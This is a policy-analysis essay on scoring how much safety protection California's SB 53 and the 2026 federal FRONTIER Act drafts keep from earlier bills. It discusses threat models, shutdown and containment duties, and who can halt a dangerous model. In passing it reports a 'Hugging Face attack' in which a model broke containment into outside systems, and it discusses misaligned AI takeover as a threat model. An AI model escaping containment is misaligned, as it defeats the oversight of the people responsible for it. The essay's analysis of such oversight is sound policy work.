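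### When a provision has a negative weight

Shutdown capability has a weight of 0 in the power concentration list, but a scorer who thinks the duty gives power to whoever controls the switch could make that weight negative. Suppose this scorer changes it to −50 and keeps the other weights the same.

The weights now add up to 50. SB 53 still keeps 52.5 points because it dropped the shutdown duty entirely, so its score is 52.5 / 50, or 105%.

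That number is correct, but it is easy to misread as a law that survived intact with a small improvement. In fact, this scorer thinks lawmakers threw away 47.5 points of protection and also removed 50 points of harm. The trouble gets worse as the negative weight grows:

| Weight of shutdown capability | Value of SB 1047 | Value of SB 53 | Retention score | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52.5 | 52.5% | −47.5 |
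| −50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105% | +2.5 |
| −90 | 10 | 52.5 | 525% | +42.5 |
| −100 | 0 | 52.5 | Undefined | +52.5 |
| −110 | −10 | 52.5 | −525% | +62.5 |

In the last row, the scorer thinks SB 1047 was slightly harmful and SB 53 is clearly good, yet the percentage is a large negative number. If both texts were harmful, the percentage would be positive, so a law worth −20 that replaced one worth −10 would score 200% despite doing twice as much harm. The change in value gives a sensible result in every row.

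Percentages go wrong in the same way in ordinary life. Puzzlewocky's *A Profit Percentage Puzzler* cites mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's rule not to talk about percentages of numbers when the numbers might be negative. A 2011 claim in support of Wisconsin's governor was that more than half of US job growth in June had come from his state. This was technically true, since Wisconsin had added 9,500 jobs that month and the country 18,000. But job losses in many states had made the national total small, and neighbouring Minnesota could have claimed 70% of the same growth.

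Health economists often judge a treatment by its cost per unit of health gained, but this ratio misleads when the health gain is close to zero or negative. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* explains their standard solution, net benefit, which puts a money value on the health gained and subtracts the cost. Net benefit still gives a sensible ordering when an effect is zero or changes sign, and analysts can add it up across several areas, which they can't do with ratios. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, a study of heart patients in Australia, describes net benefit as the preferred measure to report whenever the ratio is negative.

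The equivalent for a law is to report the values of the earlier and final texts and the difference between them. A scorer should switch to these three figures as soon as any weight is negative. If the negative weight is small, the percentage can appear next to them, but if it is large, the percentage is better left out.

### One score for someone who holds all three views

Suppose someone doesn't know which danger to fear most and gives each of the three views a one-third chance of being the right account of how a catastrophe would happen. There are two reasonable ways to combine the scores, and they give different answers.

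The simple way is to average them. (34.5 + 32.5 + 52.5) / 3 is 39.8%.

The other way starts from how much SB 1047 would have achieved under each view. Let one unit be a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that SB 1047 would have been worth 6 units if misuse is the danger, 3 if misalignment is, and 1 if power concentration is. The Delphi panel thought the three dangers about equally likely, so a scorer who trusts that panel would get such uneven figures mainly by believing that SB 1047 would have done more about some dangers than others. That belief is plausible, since a company usually wants to stop terrorists from using its product, while its own leaders might be the ones seizing power.

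| Threat model | Value of SB 1047 (units) | Retention score | Value of SB 53 (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 34.5% | 2.07 |
| Misalignment | 3 | 32.5% | 0.975 |
| Power concentration | 1 | 52.5% | 0.525 |
| Total | 10 | 35.7% | 3.57 |

With equal credence in each of the three dangers, the expected value of each law is a third of its total, so SB 1047 was worth 3.33 units and SB 53 is worth 1.19, or 35.7% as much. Someone who thinks all three dangers are real can add the units without dividing by three and will get the same percentage.

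The average, 39.8%, is the score to expect from one of the three scorers picked at random. It counts keeping half of a large benefit the same as keeping half of a tiny one. The 35.7% figure matters more to a legislator or campaigner because it measures how much of the protection they expected from SB 1047 is left in SB 53. It is lower because the view with the highest retention score is also the one under which SB 1047 achieved least.

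The same calculation produces a combined list of weights, which is easier to criticize than a single percentage:

| Provision | Average of the three lists | Weighted by units (6, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 21.7 | 30.5 |
| Independent audit | 18.3 | 17 |
| Shutdown capability | 10 | 10.5 |
| Incident reporting | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 21.7 | 12 |
| Compute reporting | 11.7 | 14.5 |

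Most of the difference between 39.8% and 35.7% comes from whistleblower protections. SB 53 kept these best, and they lose almost half their weight when the units count.

The units are the weakest part of the calculation. Reversing them, so that SB 1047 was worth 1, 3 and 6, raises the combined score to 44.7%. But with any positive units, the combined score stays between 32.5% and 52.5%, the lowest and highest of the three separate scores.

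Negative weights make the choice of method more important. When the power concentration scorer gives shutdown capability −50, SB 1047 is worth only 0.5 units under that view, while SB 53 is still worth 0.525. The average of the three percentages rises from 39.8% to 57.3% because one of them is now 105%. The calculation with units gives 3.57 / 9.5, or 37.6%, less than two points above its earlier result. The smaller change is more sensible because SB 1047 was worth the least under the view that changed.

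### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who compare AI to electricity, object to this kind of exercise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI carry no authority because forecasters have no sound method for making them.

They consider three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do for car crashes, but no past event is similar enough. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with the record of smaller asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late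 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

A good track record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so may overstate the probability of rare events by a factor of thousands. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse.

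They think this matters because a democratic government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and a number nobody can justify isn't an explanation. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

Their argument undermines the units most. The scores for a single threat model are less vulnerable to it, because the overall probability cancels out of them. Someone who accepts the objection can still publish three separate scores without combining them. The weights are also personal judgements, and a critic could fairly call them guesses. A scorer can best defend each weight by giving reasons that other people can check, such as the dates of the OpenAI incident.

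The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction, while SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Estimates of the risk of a large cyberattack can draw on past attacks, but there has been no takeover by misaligned AI on which to base an estimate.

One commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which a general probability of doom doesn't include. This second problem is worse for retention scores, because the units in the combined score are estimates of that change, and there is even less evidence for them than for the probabilities.

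### Choosing provisions that help under every view

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is for governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who raised uncertainty added that the policies should also work if the risk is high. For a weakened law, this means asking which lost duty would be worth restoring whichever threat model turns out to be right. The gain from fully restoring a provision is its weight multiplied by the share that lawmakers removed:

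| Provision restored to SB 1047's version | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Compute reporting | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Incident reporting | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Pre-deployment testing | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Shutdown capability | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Audits are the clear choice to restore, although only the scorer who fears power concentration ranks them as the single most valuable provision. They add at least 15 points under every view, three times the smallest gain from any other provision. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each danger is. The 15-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with fixed legal duties, while auditors under SB 53 would mostly check whether a company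 followed a framework it wrote itself.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis. They built 28 scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and power concentration, choosing them for variety rather than likelihood. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario and compared several rules for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, and another considers only the worst scenarios.

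Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. If this result held up, a government could act without first agreeing on which danger is most likely. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, the research team did the rating itself, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative.

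They also found an exception that applies to laws. When they counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilizing institutions fell almost to the bottom, and containing a deployed model came first. Provisions that help a little against every danger can outrank one that would be decisive against a single danger. Shutdown capability is last in the table because it does nothing against a takeover by a company's own leaders, yet it offers the largest gain against misalignment. Someone who is fairly sure that misaligned AI is the main danger would be wrong to drop it for the sake of agreement.

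Scores that avoid probabilities still depend on judgement. Mengesha and colleagues point out that leaving out weights is itself a stance, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weighting. The same is true of the three threat models. If a scorer followed Mengesha and colleagues in counting biological and cyber misuse as separate threats, misuse would make up two of the four threat models being averaged. With the same misuse weights for both, the average score for SB 53 would fall from 39.8% to 38.5%. This effect is small, but it would be larger if the misuse score were further from the others.

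### Testing a score and reporting a range

A scorer should publish a range as well as a single figure, and a few reruns of the formula are enough to produce one. The table uses two tests:

- The retained shares vary between a strict and a generous reading. The strict reading gives testing 0.3, incident reporting 0.3 and whistleblower protections 0.5. The generous one gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and gives audits 0.1 for the disclosure rules. Shutdown capability and compute reporting stay at 0.
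- Ten points of weight move between provisions, in whichever direction changes the score most. With the original shares, the limit on disagreement guarantees that this can't change the score by more than 8 points.

| Threat model | Score | Shares varied | Weights varied | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 34.5% | 19–40.5% | 27–42.5% | 15–49.5% |
| Misalignment | 32.5% | 18–38% | 24.5–40.5% | 13–47% |
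| Power concentration | 52.5% | 30–59.5% | 44.5–60.5% | 25–68.5% |

Reading the statute strictly or generously changes the scores more than a ten-point change in weights does. A stricter reading lowers all three scores together, so their overlapping ranges don't put their order in doubt. The power concentration score is the highest under both readings.

Knowing which judgement causes most of the uncertainty also helps a scorer decide which parts of the statute to study further. For the misuse scorer, testing accounts for 12 of the 21.5 points between the strict and generous readings. For the power concentration scorer, whistleblower protections account for 18 of 29.5 points. For the misalignment scorer, testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protections contribute 6 points each.

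Penalties need a separate test because they affect every duty. If a scorer thinks SB 53's lower maximum fine makes all its duties 10% less effective, each score falls by a tenth, to about 31%, 29% and 47%.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Write down the baseline text, the threat model and the actors it includes, and the date from which the danger is serious.
2. Calculate the score, and check that the trade-offs behind the weights are ones you would defend.
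3. Rerun it with a strict and a generous retained share for each provision, and note which provision changes the result most.
4. Move ten points of weight in each direction.
5. Rerun it with a different baseline if there is a realistic one. For SB 53, switching to the July 2025 draft raises the equal-weight score by 25 points, more than most of the other tests do.
6. If any weight is negative, or if you are combining threat models, report the value of both texts in units and vary the units as well.
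7. Publish the shares and weights with the result, so that a reader who disagrees with one number can change it.

For SB 53 measured against SB 1047 as passed, the published line would be: misuse 34.5% (15–49.5%), misalignment 32.5% (13–47%), power concentration 52.5% (25–68.5%).

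## Reading published verdicts on SB 53 and the 2026 federal drafts

Most published verdicts on AI laws come without weights or retained shares. A reader who wants to compare two of them has to infer each one's assumptions from its wording, and may find that the authors agree about the danger but disagree about something else.

### Working back from a verdict

Five assumptions matter most:

- Look for the baseline in the comparisons. "Weaker" implies an earlier text, while "first in the nation" compares the law with having no law.
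- Look for the threat model in the examples. An author who mentions only bioweapons and hackers is probably thinking about misuse.
- The provisions an author discusses at length are a rough guide to the weights. They are only rough, because an author may also dwell on whatever changed most.
- Phrases such as "starting point" imply a timeline with room for later amendments.
- The author's interest depends on who gains if people believe the verdict. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to check what the author left out.

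If the author doesn't state one of these, the reader should leave it blank. Using an author's workplace to guess what they fear would assume from the start that threat models explain everything.

### Six verdicts on SB 53

The "weaker sequel" verdict comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published before Newsom signed SB 53. It notes that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown controls and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It also suggests that Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because it required only transparency.

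Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press) that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the law on ten principles and found partial or vague alignment at best. It concluded that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions, whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

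SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Anthropic endorsed the bill because it would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory", as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. John Bailey's October 2026 report for AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

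| Verdict | Baseline | Danger named | Provisions stressed | Timing | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety: weaker sequel | SB 1047 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers | No date for the danger | Nonprofit working on AI safety |
| Winshell: weakened after lobbying | An earlier, stricter text | Accidents, cybercrime and other catastrophes | Safety and liability duties | Written within a day of the signing | Local newsroom |
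| Stanford Law School: partial or vague | Ten principles | Catastrophic risk, plus data and explainability problems | Missing audits, release ban and shutdown duty | Rates the law as enacted | University |
| Wiener: good national standard | No federal law | Risk in general | Transparency | Too soon to judge; audits may return | Wrote the bill and was running for Congress |
| Anthropic: level playing field | No law | Capabilities that threaten public safety | Disclosure | Pressure to cut safety work grows with capability | Must obey the law, but already did much of it |
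| AEI: right starting point | Prescriptive rules | Risks from the most powerful models | Transparency | Detailed rules would soon be out of date | Think tank |

The Center for AI Safety's and Anthropic's seemingly opposed verdicts on SB 53 are compatible, because the bill can be much weaker than SB 1047 and still better than nothing.

The Stanford analysis shows how much the baseline matters. It rates each principle on a four-level scale starting at 0 ("absent"), and SB 53 gets 11 of 30 points, or 37%. That is close to the misuse scorer's 34.5%, but the Stanford figure compares the law with an ideal, and two of its zeros are for training data and explainability, which frontier AI bills mostly don't address. The analysis notes that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles, including safety, accountability and governance. If SB 1047 had rated one level higher than SB 53 on those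 three and the same on the rest, it would have had 14 points, and SB 53's score would be 79% of that. With full marks on all three, SB 1047 would have had 17 points, and SB 53's score would be 65% of that.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the law "a critical first step", meaning that it produces evidence for later rules. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This verdict, like AEI's, depends on there being time for the next step. The report discloses that one contributor now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI. They worked on the report before taking these jobs, so the jobs are weak evidence of bias.

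The harshest criticism of SB 53 as too strict came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group. IAPP quotes its claim that the bill imposed "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship. Like Anthropic, the Chamber compares the law with a California without it, but the Chamber counts the law's burdens, which a retention score leaves out.

Commentators also disagree about enforcement. Lily Li, a lawyer whom IAPP interviewed, thinks consumers could sue companies for unfair trade practices and use the companies' published safety disclosures as evidence. If she is right, a duty to disclose has more force than the Stanford analysis allows, and the retained shares for SB 53 should rise a little under every threat model.

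In February, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law, but after the Hugging Face attack he called its failure to cover the incident a mistake. The attack gave him new evidence about what the law would cover. That evidence changes a retained share, so his view could shift without any change in what he feared.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. They then split the draft into separate bills for the committees responsible for each subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

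The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes the tiers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework is adequate, including for the company's internal use of the model.

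That last duty goes further than SB 1047's audits, which would have checked compliance. But the June draft, another possible baseline, required more frequent audits of large developers, one every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A scorer who starts from that draft would see the July bill halve the frequency of compliance audits and add a deeper check for the few biggest companies.

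*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a July commentary, called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet and raised the concern that Congress could water it down. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, praised the bill and asked for one change, that the government be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models.

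### Federal override of state laws

Under federal preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the exceptions, including general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, and protections for minors. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

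A scorer has to compare a preemptive federal bill with the state laws it could replace. Suppose the scorer values a state's audit duty at 20 points and the federal one at 15. If the federal law is a ceiling, it replaces the state duty and the country loses 5 points. If it is a floor, the stricter state duty survives and nothing is lost. A federal law also protects people in states that have no such law, but that gain may be small for frontier models, because a developer that changes its testing to satisfy Illinois has changed it for everybody.

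Override also prevents states from passing stronger laws later, and how much that matters depends on the timeline. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. If the freeze had started in January 2027, the short-timeline scorer from the discussion of timelines would expect 60% of the risk to fall within it, and the long-timeline scorer would expect 12%. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, made the short-timeline argument at a panel on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

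Fiefia has a stake in this. The White House called his AI bill "unfixable" in February, and the bill failed in the Utah Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

Industry groups argue for preemption on grounds of cost. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that preemption isn't a goal in itself and that companies want one consistent set of rules. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so it is very little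 evidence of what complying with frontier safety rules costs.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The table combines that comparison with the accounts from amuse on X and Baker Botts.

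| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest companies | Regular reviews by evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Halting a model | Emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk, with limited court review | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
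| Where the October draft goes further | | Company security, containment failures and risks from automated AI research |

Critics object mainly to how the draft handles blocking dangerous models. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that a halt might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft never tells the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He thought the draft probably made it harder to get an order against a frontier model than under existing law, because other authorities would lose the power to act.

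One lawsuit illustrates the objection. According to the newsletter thezvi, eight states are suing OpenAI and asking a court to stop further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. A law that bars states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk might well end such a case.

A blocking order comes from the government, while a shutdown duty requires the company to be able to carry one out. Baker Botts lists testing, safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protections and incident reports among the draft's duties, but no duty to maintain a shutdown capability. If the draft also stopped states from requiring that capability, a court could order a halt that the company was not equipped to perform.

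Critics also worried about outside evaluators. The developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The opposite danger is a shortage of evaluators. If only three firms qualify for a licence and each review takes nine months, amuse on X argues, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this, by having the Government Accountability Office examine the market for assessors every year.

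Wiener questioned whether the draft met Anthropic's own standard. In June the company had said it would accept a federal law in place of state laws only if that law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticized the draft from the other side, saying that a lower threshold for frontier models could catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

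### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, replied on 18 October. thezvi reprinted most of his statement with a rebuttal. Cimino made these commitments and concessions:

- The company would rewrite the preemption section to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model.
- It was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which came from California's law.
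- The company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.
- In the coming months it would explore how the government could adjust the pace of AI development across the industry.

He defended the court's role in blocking models. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a guard against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure with urgent workplace safety cases, where the government also goes to court.

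The newsletter replied that this comparison supports the critics, because in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. It also argued that the stakes were different, since a mistake with frontier AI could mean permanently losing control over the future. It credited the draft with letting a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, which it said earlier proposals had not done.

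One of his criticisms is that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The attack would not have triggered a blocking order, but Cimino says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which describes the attack well.

Whether a strict court is a good idea depends on how harmful abusive halts are compared with missed justified ones. Suppose Commerce makes ten requests to halt a model, eight of them justified and two intended to punish a company the president dislikes. A strict court grants two of the justified requests and neither of the abusive ones, while a lenient court grants all ten. The strict court prevents two abuses but misses six justified halts, so it does better only if an abuse is more than three times as harmful as a missed halt. Someone who fears misaligned AI will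 probably doubt that abuses are that much worse, while someone who fears a government takeover may believe it and may also expect far more than two abusive requests.

Hashim suspects the company's motive is more ordinary: a capricious executive branch has targeted it, and it now wants to protect itself. This is hard to distinguish from a principled fear of government power, because both lead to the same court procedure. The rest of the draft is better evidence of motive. Cimino used the danger of abuse to defend the blocking rule, but not the weak evaluator rules or the wide override of state law, and he promised to revise the override. A fear of abuse can't explain those parts if the company didn't offer it as the reason. They could instead reflect commercial interest, hasty drafting, or a guess about what Congress would pass.

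### From the election to December

Anthropic had not released a revised text by 22 October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the new version, whose revised preemption clause would leave more protective state laws in force. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. As of 29 November,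 she had not released the full text.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. There it will face competing proposals. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says outside audits alone are not enough. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

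Between July and late November, the baseline for scoring changed more than the text did. In July the FRONTIER Act looked strong because Congress had passed nothing like it. By October the critics were judging Anthropic's draft against it, and by late November its own sponsor was treating the July version as too weak.

### Which explanation fits each dispute

If threat models drive these disagreements, people on opposite sides should usually name different dangers. When both sides name the same danger, something else must explain their disagreement. The table applies that test to eight disputes.

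| Dispute | Do both sides name the same danger? | What best explains the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is SB 53 weak (Center for AI Safety) or valuable (Anthropic)? | Largely | Baseline |
| Does SB 53 help (Anthropic) or chill business (Chamber of Progress)? | The Chamber stresses cost | Commercial interest and the weight given to costs |
| Is disclosure toothless (Stanford) or a basis for lawsuits (Li)? | Their argument is about the same duties | Enforcement |
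| Should rules focus on frontier models or on the industries using AI? | No | Threat model |
| Should a court stand between Commerce and a dangerous model? | Partly | Threat model, trust in government, commercial interest |
| Can private verifiers replace government review? | Yes | Enforcement |
| Should federal law be a ceiling or a floor? | Often | Override, cost and timeline |
| Should the government ban superintelligence? | No | Threat model |

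Writers at AEI disagree about where to aim AI rules. Bailey's report praises the state laws on frontier models, while Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in every industry that applies AI matters just as much. Howell attributes more of the danger to how AI is used, so on that view a frontier law can address less of it.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill is the clearest case of a threat model reversing a verdict. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks it as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A scorer who fears misaligned AI could give such controls a large positive weight, while one who fears an overly powerful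 state could give them a negative one. But R Street may simply oppose heavy regulation of any industry, which would lead to the same verdict without a threat model.

Of these eight disputes, the threat model best explains two and partly explains a third. The eight were hand-picked, so the count can't show how common each cause is. It may also understate the effect of threat models, because the bills and most of the verdicts use nearly the same legal definition of catastrophe, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An author who privately fears a coup by a company's leaders has little reason to mention it when judging a law that doesn't address one.

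The SB 53 verdicts are also a weak test because the law scored almost the same on the misuse and misalignment lists, so honest scorers with either fear would publish similar verdicts anyway. Only a scorer worried about power concentration would differ noticeably, reporting that more of the law had survived.

The federal dispute fits the main claim better. The angriest argument was about halting a model, and the lists of weights differ more only on testing and whistleblower protections. So threat models may be more useful for predicting which provision people will fight over than which side they will take.

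### Allies who disagree

People who share a threat model can still disagree about compromise. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that his priority is catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue aims their operators didn't intend. He wanted Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation. The blog thezvi expresses much the same fear but now finds the compromise in that bill unacceptable. It argues that the case for acting has grown stronger and that the outgoing Congress is the wrong one to bargain with. The two differ over the realistic baseline, meaning what Congress would pass if the bill failed.

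The groups also disagree about how far to trust private checkers. Fathom thinks competing licensed verifiers can keep up with a technology that moves faster than any law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts private assurance only later, once a healthy market exists and the government approves the firms. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists that the government must always be able to act when the private layer fails, and that a bill without such minimum conditions should not override any state's frontier AI law. Both groups want to prevent the same catastrophes, but they would give audits different weights because they disagree about whether a paid auditor will report bad news about its client.
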